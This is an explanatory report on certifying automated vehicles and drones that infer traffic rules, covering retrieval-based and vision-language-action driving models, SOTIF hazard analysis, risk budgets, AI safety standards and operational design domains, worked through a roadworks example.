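# Certifying vehicles and drones whose AI infers its own operating rules

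## How a system infers its rules, and what a certificate asserts

In certification, a government authority, or a manufacturer answerable to one, declares that a product meets stated safety requirements. For most of the history of cars and aircraft, engineers tested the machine's brakes, lights and structure against written standards, while a different office examined the driver or pilot on the rules of conduct. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, concludes that separate rules for human drivers and their vehicles do not suit automated vehicles. Drones that fly without a pilot's commands put aviation authorities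 in a similar position.

Machine learning adds a further difficulty. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most driving models acquire their driving behaviour implicitly from recorded data, and that they have no equivalent of the theory test on traffic law that people take for a driving licence. Some newer systems also produce inferred rules, which are rules of conduct that a system works out while operating, from its surroundings or from a text, instead of following a stored instruction.

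Roadworks show why a system might need to infer its rules. Suppose a car approaches roadworks on a city street where the traffic light is red and the painted lane runs straight into a row of cones. A worker looks at the car and waves it forward, across the centre line and past the light. The gesture contradicts both the light and the paint, and local law determines which prevails. The Swedish driving-theory site ikorkort.nu ranks a police officer's signal above traffic lights, lights above signs, and signs above general rules. It also lists other people with authority to direct traffic, including road workers with a red flag. On that list the worker's authority depends on the flag, so a wave from a worker without one may be only a courtesy, and a car that followed it would be running a red light.

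### Four designs

In the oldest design, engineers write the rules. Researchers often use temporal logic, a formal language for stating when a rule applies and what the vehicle must then do. Anyone trained in the notation can read the rules and object to them. Jian and colleagues say such rule bases are slow to build, expensive to maintain when the law changes, and hard to extend to complex real situations. At the roadworks, the behaviour of a car of this design depends on what its programmers foresaw. If somebody wrote an exception for a worker with a flag, and the cameras detect the flag, the car proceeds. Without that exception, it waits at the red light.

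A frozen model with implicit rules has no such list. "Frozen" means that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change after approval. It is usually an end-to-end model, a single trained model that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. It stops at red lights because the drivers in its training recordings did, and no line of code or single parameter holds the rule. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes such models as brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where there are few examples. Their behaviour at the roadworks depends on how closely the scene resembles something in the recordings.

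Other frozen models infer a rule from context at run time. Their parameters stay fixed, but a sign, a gesture or a page of a local driving code changes what they treat as permitted. Two identical copies can therefore follow opposite rules in different cities on the same day.

Finally, a model may keep learning in service. Its parameters then change, so after some weeks the authority's approval refers to a model that no longer exists. Aviation authorities distinguish systems that have finished learning from those still learning for this reason. A developer can instead collect data from a fleet, retrain the model in the laboratory and send out an update. Each update is a new frozen model that an authority can examine before release.

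The two frozen designs are the main subject here. Both give a certificate a fixed object to refer to, but neither comes with a complete written account of its rules. The two designs overlap. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats models that reason in language as an extension of models that go straight from images to action, and some current models switch between the two modes as they drive.

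### Retrieving a rule from a handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, an early system of the run-time type, built to let a car trained in one place drive in another. LLaDA works on text throughout and takes four inputs: the plan an ordinary planner has already made, the complete driver handbook of the place, a description of the scene, and a description of anything unexpected. The descriptions can come from a person or from a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text.

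GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, first picks one or two keywords from the plan and the unexpected event. A search then finds the handbook paragraphs that contain those keywords. GPT-4 receives these paragraphs with the plan and generates a revised plan, again as a sentence. A downstream planner converts that sentence into points for the car to drive through. Nobody retrains the model at any stage.

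In an example from Li and colleagues, a car in New York City plans to turn right at a red light, and cross traffic honks at it. LLaDA retrieves the local rule from a handbook and changes the plan to no right turn on red. For the same plan in San Francisco, it instructs the car to stop completely, yield to pedestrians and turn unless a sign forbids it. Without the handbook, the language model could not give accurate local instructions, which is fair evidence that the rule came from the retrieved text. LLaDA's guidance had only a slight effect on actual path planning. With a planner tuned on Singapore data and tested in Boston, it cut the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres.

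Li and colleagues report that the system was too slow to run inside a car's control loop and was sensitive to the quality of the scene description. That sensitivity could decide the outcome at the roadworks. If the description reads "red light, cones ahead, person at the roadside", the keyword is likely to be "red light". The search would then return the paragraphs on stopping, and the model would never receive the paragraph about workers who direct traffic. GPT-4 could reason without error from what it received and still give the wrong instruction.

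Later work confirms that retrieval is a weak point. *Driving with Regulation* (2024), which describes another system that looks up traffic regulations and checks proposed actions against them, calls selecting the applicable rules a major challenge. Jian and colleagues warn that a search for "work zone" can return general speed-limit provisions instead of the duties specific to work zones. They tested a related task, matching 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the road situations each one covers. A standard retrieval method found 92.5% of the correct situations, but only 39.7% of the situations it proposed were correct. Their own method, which ties the model to a fixed taxonomy of 227 road and traffic features, raised the share of correct proposals to 76.3%, which still leaves about one in four wrong.

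### Reasoning from the scene

A vision-language-action model combines these stages in one trained system that takes camera images, generates text about them and outputs a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo series is a well-documented example. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) divides the model's operation into preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing.

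In preprocessing, the system converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes. It can also include text, such as a navigation instruction. In the reasoning stage, a vision-language model generates a short statement that links one driving decision to its observed causes, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. An example is "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk." A second component, the action expert, then refines random noise into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. Postprocessing uses a simple model of vehicle motion to convert these into 64 positions, ten per second, covering 6.4 seconds of driving.

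With *x* for everything the system receives, *c* for the written reason and *a* for the path, the process has two draws:

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The path depends on the written reason and also directly on *x*. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access at every layer to the stored internal values for the images, the motion history and the prompt, as well as for the written reason. It can therefore produce a path from the images while giving the written reason little weight.

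This process uses no legal text. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1* reproduces the model's standing instruction, which is to reason about the driving process and then produce a path. The instruction contains no traffic code. An engineer can switch LLaDA from California's rules to New York's by changing the handbook, but Alpamayo has to get the New York rule from the scene, its training or any text that accompanies the route.

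The training labels show how much of a rule the model can express. NVIDIA's annotators chose from a closed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, and attached causes from an open-ended list. The closed list includes stopping at a red light and yielding to pedestrians or emergency vehicles, but not passing a red light on a worker's order. An annotator would presumably label a clip of this as ordinary driving at a target speed and record the worker as a cause. The suggested attributes for people and vehicles include type, position and motion but not gesture, although annotators may add others.

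Speed is no longer the obstacle it was for LLaDA. NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to get from input to path in road tests. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a compact version that takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on an in-car computer. To save computation, it generates a written reason only when needed, so an investigator may find no statement of the rule the car was following during routine driving.

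### Whether the written reason governs the path

A regulator can treat the written reason as the missing specification, and pass or fail the system by comparing it with the law, only if the path follows that reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether it does in four driving models. They kept the camera images fixed, replaced the model's own reason with an altered one (changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example) and measured how far the path moved. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

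The sentence influences Alpamayo-1.5's path, but far less than the images do. Changing the decision in the sentence moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Two models from other groups, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to removing the text or replacing it with meaningless filler than to changing what it said.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in the unaltered reason with the direction of the path. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset for AutoVLA, and in 71 of 155, slightly less than half, for Alpamayo-1.5. The second result may understate the agreement because the comparison uses only the end point of the path. A car that nudged around a parked truck and returned to its line within six seconds could count as a mismatch. The text-replacement test avoids this problem by averaging over the whole path. NVIDIA reported that reinforcement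 learning, a training stage that rewards desired outputs, improved the agreement between reason and action by 37%, but the connection could still be loose after an improvement of that size.

The reason may also name the wrong cause. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls an object "active" if removing it would change what the car does, and "a distractor" if it is visible but irrelevant. At the roadworks, a competent driver treats the worker as active. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about such distinctions. Most questions had only two possible answers. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Accuracy on the questions did not correlate with accuracy of the driven path.

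Roadworks are hard in this respect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, found that vision-language models detect cones and barriers but still reason from familiar elements such as traffic lights and pedestrians. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) reported that models without special training failed to understand traffic gestures, and *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) concluded that interpreting gestures from images alone is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical decisions. Both gesture studies were pilots, and a model trained specifically on gestures could do better. Still, the findings suggest that, in the case of the worker at the red light, the model is apt to miss the wave and give the light too much weight.

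### What a certificate asserts

Certification relies on a specification, a list of requirements that the product must meet. A useful requirement is precise enough to test, such as "from 50 km/h, the car stops before the line at a red light". For an ADS, the specification includes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, such as road type, weather and area.

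Verification checks whether the product meets its specification. Engineers run the braking test and inspect the code that implements the requirement. Validation checks whether the product is safe and suitable in actual use, including in situations that the specification left out. A car that stops at every red light, as specified, can pass verification but fail validation because it blocks a junction while a worker waves it on. The standard ISO 21448 covers such failures under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in specification or performance, as opposed to faults.

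Legal systems differ in how they grant permission based on this evidence. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, a government authority approves a type of vehicle or system before sale. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles, a technical service tests the samples, and every later vehicle of the type must match the approved one. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals under it.

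In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards and may then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later test or investigate the vehicles and order a recall. The certification covers only compliance with those standards, so it gives no assurance about conduct that no standard describes.

The aviation authority approves airworthiness in two steps. It first approves the design against requirements that it settles with the applicant at the start. It then certifies that each aircraft conforms to that design and is in a condition for safe flight. Many small drones do not need this approval because authorities limit where and how they fly instead.

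### Where the chain breaks

All of these procedures let an authority or a manufacturer make a general claim based on a limited number of tests. This is possible because the written requirement defines a class of situations. Engineers can check that the design handles the whole class, and the tests then confirm their analysis at chosen points. If the requirement reads "treat the red light as void when a worker with a red flag signals to proceed", a reader can see that the flag matters and that the colour of the worker's jacket does not.

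A manufacturer can still write a top-level requirement for a system that infers its rules, such as "the vehicle complies with local traffic law". This requirement is very broad, since the 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic* defines domestic legislation as the entire body of national or local laws and regulations in force. The specification lacks the detailed requirements that say what compliance means when the vehicle meets a particular worker and traffic light. The model fills in those details while driving, so the engineer has nothing to compare its behaviour with and cannot verify it at that level.

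An engineer can still test the car by hiring an actor, setting out cones and watching what the car does. But somebody has to decide the correct response for each staged scene, and a pass is evidence about that scene and others that resemble it in ways the model happens to detect. No one can tell from the parameters whether the result still holds at dusk, or with a paddle in place of the flag, so the engineer has to test again.

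Freezing the model guarantees that the car on the road has the same parameters as the car in the test, but not that it will follow the same rules. In a system like LLaDA, the handbook, the keyword search and the scene descriptions also determine the rule, so a new edition of the handbook can change the car's conduct without changing the model's parameters. An approval that covers only the model leaves these parts out. Test results can also be hard to repeat when a system samples its output at random. NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model from which developers can derive in-car versions, samples this way but sets a fixed seed before each run. Without the fixed seed, the same scene could produce a different reason and a different path.

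Governments could restore part of the missing layer by making traffic rules machine-readable, as ITF recommends. Engineers would then have a written text to test against for speed limits, turning bans and similar provisions. Such a database could also record that a worker with a flag overrides the traffic light, but not that the person now standing beside the cones is such a worker, or that an arm movement means "go".

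Validation judges outcomes, so it doesn't require knowing the rule in advance, and most of the burden of proof shifts to it. Instead of saying that a product conforms to its specification, an authority can therefore say that a particular version, with particular supporting texts and within a stated ODD, behaved acceptably in a sample of situations, and that the manufacturer has given reasons to think the sample represents the rest.

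## Hazard analysis under the SOTIF standard when the specification is incomplete

Before a manufacturer can argue that its tests represent the driving conditions it did not test, it needs a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the vehicle could hurt someone. For cars, engineers work mainly from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers systems that work as built but still behave dangerously.

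### Why a car without faults can act wrongly

Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a malfunction, such as brakes that engage without a command, and rate the resulting event on three scales. Severity is how badly it could injure people, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and controllability is how easily someone could avert the harm. The combined ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be. Low combinations of ratings receive the label "quality management" instead of a level.

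A malfunction is a deviation from the intended function, so the analysis must start from a description of that function. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) acknowledges that the older standard assumes the intended function is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind a BMW motorway system, illustrates the consequence with a pothole. If the specification requires the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, engineers will analyse what happens when it fails to slow. Without that requirement, a car that hits the pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, and the analysis produces no safety measure. The car that waits at the red light despite the worker's wave has not malfunctioned in this sense either.

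ISO 26262 also expects engineers to resolve every error they find, which Werling and colleagues consider unworkable for perception. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with a distance error of at most 1 m. Extensive testing will always turn up violations, which the developer can make rarer but cannot rule out for every new combination of conditions.

The rating scheme can also lead engineers to set real hazards aside. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analysed a hands-off driving feature for motorways. In their scenario, the car misjudges its position and offers the feature on an ordinary road beside the motorway. The ISO 26262 analysis assigned no integrity level, partly because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis gave the same severity and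 controllability ratings but required further assessment of the remaining risk because both were above zero. Exposure does not affect that decision, so engineers cannot drop a situation merely because it is rare.

### The terms and steps of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with two kinds of insufficiency rather than with faults. An insufficiency of specification is a flaw in the written requirements, often an omission, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy.

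An insufficiency causes no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The classifier's inaccuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. Harm follows only if the scene also includes someone who could be hurt, such as a driver following behind, and nobody regains control in time.

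ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers change the design and test it until the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving, simulation and analysis, and handle each one they find the same way. Known harmless scenarios need no change, but nobody can tell in advance which unknown scenarios are harmless.

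The manufacturer defines acceptable risk by setting an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. It then sets a validation target, a test result that would support the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO does not specify the numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing them, including that the new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces and that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. These principles can lead to different numbers for the same car.

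The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, under which the manufacturer monitors vehicles in use, evaluates problems and resolves them. ISO has marked that edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for revision, but it still applies in late 2026. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The new version reached an early stage, the study of a working draft, on 3 July 2026, and its stated scope is unchanged. ISO is further along in revising ISO 26262, and opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026.

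### The procedure at the roadworks

Suppose a manufacturer applies ISO 21448 to the case of the worker at the red light. The vehicle's function is to drive through city streets, including roadworks, while obeying local traffic law. The engineers look for hazardous behaviour and its possible causes, and might record the following.

| Hazardous behaviour | Insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
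| The car waits at the red light and blocks the junction | Specification: no exception for a worker with a red flag | A worker with a flag signals the car to proceed |
| The car passes the red light without authority | Specification: the exception does not require a flag | A worker without a flag gives a courtesy wave |
| The car follows the painted lane into the work area | Performance: the camera misses the cones | Low sun behind the cones |

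Severity is high where cross traffic or workers are present, and a driverless car has nobody on board to take control, so all three entries need treatment. Possible measures under ISO 21448 include system modification, functional restriction and handing over authority. For a car with written rules, the first two entries are easy to repair because an engineer can add the exception or make it depend on the flag.

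Restricting the ODD to exclude roadworks would still require the car to recognise roadworks so that it could avoid them. The low sun that hides the cones could also prevent the car from detecting that it has left the ODD. The motorway feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed failed in this way. The car could instead hand the decision to a remote operator, but it would have to notice that it needs help, and the operator would still have to judge the wave from the car's cameras.

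The table is harder to use when the model infers the rule. If the only written requirement is to comply with traffic law, nothing in the specification is wrong, and a misjudged hand wave looks like a performance insufficiency. An engineer could equally say that the specification failed to explain which waves count. The choice affects the repair, because adding a sentence to the requirements of a frozen model doesn't change how the vehicle drives until somebody turns the sentence into training data or into text the model receives while driving.

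With a system that retrieves its rules, such as LLaDA, engineers can at least trace a wrong plan to an incomplete scene description. An end-to-end model may have no such intermediate output, leaving engineers with only the images and the path. They then have to guess whether the model missed the flag, misinterpreted the wave or gave the traffic light too much weight.

### A risk budget for one temporary sign

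To compare a listed hazard with an acceptance criterion, engineers need a number for it. Take a simpler roadworks hazard, a temporary sign that the car misreads. Assume, for illustration, that the car meets one temporary sign per 500 km, misreads one in 1,000 of them, and creates a hazard in one of every 100 misreadings. The risk per kilometre is the product of the three rates:

1/500 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/50,000,000

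This works out to one hazard every 50 million km. Abbaspour and colleagues give a limit of one undesired event per million km as an example of a SOTIF target. If every hazard counts as an undesired event, misread temporary signs account for 2% of that limit.

The result depends on measuring each rate under the right conditions. Temporary signs may be dirty, crooked or half hidden behind a van, so a misreading rate measured on permanent signs may not apply to them. If the car misreads one temporary sign in 20, the product rises to one in a million, and this hazard alone uses the entire allowance.

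Werling and colleagues offer a way to judge how much evidence such a rate needs. In their example, the estimated failure rate is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. If a vehicle read about 1,000 temporary signs without a mistake, the estimated misreading rate would be roughly 1 in 1,000. A test fleet that met one such sign every 500 km would have to drive 500,000 km to meet that many.

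The last rate is much harder to observe. A car that misreads one sign in 1,000 does so once every 500,000 km, so collecting 100 misreadings would take 50 million km. The fleet could expect to encounter the hazard itself once in that distance. Engineers instead have to feed false sign readings into the system, in simulation or on a test track, and record what the car does. The estimate then depends on how closely the staged traffic resembles traffic around real roadworks.

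Breaking a risk into parts can greatly reduce the testing needed when the parts fail independently. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the misses are independent, the estimated failure rate of the combined system is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car only as a whole, without measuring each sensor, would take about 100 times as many encounters to reach the same estimate.

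Redundant sensors offer less protection against a wrong rule than against a sensor failure. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner can all detect the worker correctly, and the model they feed can still misinterpret the wave. A misinterpretation in only one encounter in 10,000 would add about nine times as much risk as the combined sensor failures in the pedestrian example.

### Situations missing from the sum

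A full budget adds up the products for all the hazards on the list:

total risk = sum over listed situations + risk from unlisted situations

The calculation gives a value only for the first term. If the engineers listed only signs, a worker's wave adds nothing to their total. Suppose that a car in city traffic meets a worker who overrides a red light once per 5,000 km, chooses the wrong rule one time in five, and creates a hazard in one of 20 such errors. These figures, invented like those for the sign, give 2 hazards per million km, twice the target for the whole car. The engineers' total would still be 2 per 100 million km.

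Estimating the listed rates more precisely would not reveal this omission. Adding a margin to the budget helps only if someone knows roughly how large the missing part is. For an inferred rule, the missing part is likely to include the unusual situations that led the manufacturer to use a learned model.

Driving on real roads can set an upper limit on the second term without a list of situations, because unlisted situations occur there too. By a standard statistical rule, about 3 million km without an undesired event supports a limit of one per million km with 95% confidence. This holds only if the test driving resembles the car's later use, the software stays the same, and somebody recognises an undesired event when it happens. Much rarer outcomes, such as fatal crashes, require proportionally longer distances. Werling and colleagues call reliance on this method the "Approval Trap", because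 the driving would take a large fleet many years.

### The semantic gap

Better engineers with more time could leave fewer omissions in the specification, but it is doubtful that they could eliminate them all. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification requires. The intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the written requirements.

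They trace the gap to three causes. A city street is too complex to describe fully at design time, and it keeps changing, partly because people adapt to automated cars. The system is itself complex and has only a limited grasp of its surroundings. Developers also hand it decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement. One such decision is whether to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. Traffic law forbids it, but other drivers may expect it, and a car that obeys the law risks being hit from behind.

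The instruction "obey the road worker" has the same problem. Its writer does not mean that the car should move when the worker is greeting a colleague, when a child is still on the crossing, or when the worker has not noticed an approaching tram. The writer would agree to each exception on hearing it, but would probably not think of them all beforehand.

A machine learning model can learn from examples what nobody managed to specify. Burton and colleagues argue that the manufacturer then no longer has to derive a full specification, but instead has to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an intention that remains unwritten. The model's outputs are also hard to interpret. In their example, a classifier gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames.

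One objection is that this argument asks too much. Burton and colleagues accept that complex systems in general have some gap between intention and specification, and authorities approve them anyway. Human drivers also get a licence after a short test, without a complete specification of their conduct. But an examiner can expect a candidate to understand a wave of the hand much as other people do, and the pilot studies of gesture recognition give no basis for expecting the same of a general vision-language model.

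A regulator could also accept an incomplete specification if the car had a cautious default, such as stopping whenever it is unsure. This works when the car can tell that it is unsure and when stopping is safe. A model that confidently misreads a hand wave will not stop, and a car that stops on a tram line creates a new hazard. Burton and colleagues point out that without a backup driver, the specification must cover situations in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

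They suggest limiting the operating area, confining machine learning to narrow functions and keeping a human supervisor. Each measure reduces the gap by having the system do less, so a car meant to handle unfamiliar rules in unfamiliar places would lose much of its purpose.

### Requirements for outcomes and data

Alternatively, engineers can leave much of the behaviour unwritten and specify measurable results and properties of the training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, provides a framework for this. ISO says AI applications vary too much for it to give detailed requirements for the process or the product. Developers therefore derive safety requirements for their own AI component, define the inputs it must handle, set measures and thresholds, and manage the data from the first requirements through to maintenance. A full standard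 is at an early stage. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements, entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026.

Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example for the component that decides whether a car is inside its ODD. The component must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and vary in accuracy by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds. If the engineers find too much risk in testing, they tighten the thresholds and test again.

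A regulator can check these requirements without knowing how the model reaches its answers, but their connection to vehicle safety is not yet fully established. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To stay within one undesired event per million km, no more than one in 1,000 of these errors may lead to such an event, and the manufacturer needs separate evidence for that. The number of permitted errors also depends on what counts as a classification. The component produces at least five confidence scores per second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time instead of one.

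At the roadworks, an outcome requirement such as "no collision with a worker or with cross traffic" is clear and covers situations that nobody listed. It is less useful for checking whether the car followed the right rule. If a car passes a red light on a courtesy wave and the junction is empty, the outcome is the same as for a lawful manoeuvre. To count the event as a failure, somebody has to decide whether the wave had authority, and that requires the missing rule.

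Data requirements have a similar limit. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how to derive them from the AI's safety requirements and discusses properties such as completeness and independence. An auditor can check independence, for example between training and test recordings, without a theory of how to behave on the road, but can check completeness only against a description of what the data should contain. If the description calls for workers with flags, in daylight and at dusk, the auditor can count those recordings. But the dataset can pass the audit with no recordings of workers with paddles if nobody thought to list them.

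Even a dataset with every kind of worker may not contain the rule if the labels have no entry for it, as with NVIDIA's closed list of driving decisions. An auditor who checked only the images would miss this, so regulators would also need to examine the labels and the instructions to annotators. Together, the labels and instructions are nearly a specification of behaviour.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's overall risk limit into targets for each AI component, while ISO 21448 calls for this division but is vague about how to do it. They filled this gap with a method that combines component data, expert knowledge and large numbers of simulated drives. The method supported the approval of BMW's system for motorway traffic jams, so the division is possible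 in practice. However, that system drives at up to 60 km/h and meets no junctions with traffic lights. The method also relies on a design whose uncertainties engineers can identify part by part, which is difficult with an end-to-end model.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the University of Warwick and the driving company Wayve, concludes that compliance with standards is hard to rely on alone for end-to-end driving models. It proposes a safety case that also records objections to its claims.

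Monitoring in operation can add missing situations to the list if somebody notices them. People may complain when a vehicle blocks a junction, but probably not when it passes unlawfully through an empty one. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that when engineers retrain the model to handle a new triggering condition, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before the modified system returns to the road. Retraining can change how the model reads temporary signs, so the manufacturer has to measure the old entries in the risk budget again along with the new one.

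## Describing the conditions in which a system may operate

The rates in a risk budget hold only for the conditions in which engineers measured them. The operational design domain (ODD) defines those conditions. An authority's certificate for a vehicle also applies only within its ODD.

### How engineers write an ODD

The vocabulary comes largely from Britain. Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) set out PAS 1883, a specification for the British Standards Institution (BSI). It informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

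Both documents sort conditions into three groups. Scenery covers what does not move, such as roads, junctions, signs and roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, fog and dust, light, and the radio links some vehicles depend on. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Engineers give limits in measurable units where they can. For example, Khastgir suggests defining moderate rain as 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour and daylight as anything brighter than 2,000 lux.

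An ODD for the car in the roadworks example might look like this, with limits invented for illustration:

| Group | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Streets inside the city boundary; junctions with traffic lights; roadworks; temporary signs | Motorways; tram lanes; rail crossings |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; street-lit night; rain up to 7.6 mm/h | Snow; visibility below 200 m |
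| Dynamic elements | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 50 km/h | Own speed above 20 km/h at roadworks |

The last entry combines two attributes because the lower speed limit applies only at roadworks. ISO 34503 provides for such conditional statements as well as plain inclusions and exclusions.

Under the 2020 specification, anyone who names a broad attribute must comply with every narrower attribute listed under it. For example, a manufacturer that wrote only "temporary road structures: yes" would be claiming that its car can handle construction detours, refuse collection, roadworks and temporary signs.

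### What the certificate covers

The developer writes the operational design domain (ODD) and, before deployment, should compare it with the conditions where the vehicle will operate, which ISO calls the target operational domain. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will list everything that occurs there. It therefore asks for an ODD with an objective boundary, and a vehicle that can carry out a fallback manoeuvre when it crosses that boundary.

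Regulators also use the concept of an operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission defines automated valet parking, one of its approval categories, as a parking feature that works within an ODD. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on approving vehicles with automated driving systems. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, it becomes law for those that accept it. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the draft of an accompanying global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, weather, lighting, other road users, and speed limits, which are the only traffic rules on the list.

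Khastgir describes what a vehicle may do when conditions approach or pass the limits. It can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stopped in a stable state, or continue in a reduced mode. If a driver or remote dispatcher is on standby, it can also ask that person to take over. If rain passes 7.6 mm per hour while the sample car is halfway through the roadworks, stopping at once might block the only open lane, so the manufacturer also has to show that the car can get out of the way.

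All of this depends on the car detecting that conditions have changed. The 2020 specification required an automated driving system to monitor the attributes of its operational design domain (ODD), but excluded the requirements for that monitoring from its scope. ISO 34503 and the new guide, as drafted in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, also exclude them. A manufacturer can therefore write an ODD that fully complies with these documents without showing how often its monitor is wrong.

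### Where traffic law fits

When the worker waves the sample car past the red light, the situation meets every condition in the table. The ODD permits roadworks, daylight and pedestrians, but it does not specify whether a worker's signal takes priority over the light.

The taxonomies refer to law in several places. Khastgir's "zones" include school zones, regions or states, and areas with specific driving regulations. Road types have speed limits, and signs can be regulatory or temporary. An engineer can therefore record that different rules may apply somewhere, or that temporary signs will appear. The specification has no attribute for the content of a rule, the date of the legal text or the people who may override a sign. It includes police only as police vehicles, listed alongside ambulances. ISO 34503 has clauses on zones, signs, temporary structures and traffic agents, but none of its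 headings concerns traffic law or the authority to direct traffic.

This is partly deliberate, because ISO separates the ODD from the scenario, which adds what other road users do. The worker's presence is therefore part of the ODD, while the wave is part of a scenario. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, relied on a similar distinction in April 2026 when it proposed correcting the UN guidance on safety cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG's reason was that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

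The UN rules cover obedience to the law elsewhere, as a performance requirement. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. American regulators may also treat the subject separately. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's list of possible chapters for future guidance includes one on the laws of multiple jurisdictions and another on work zones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

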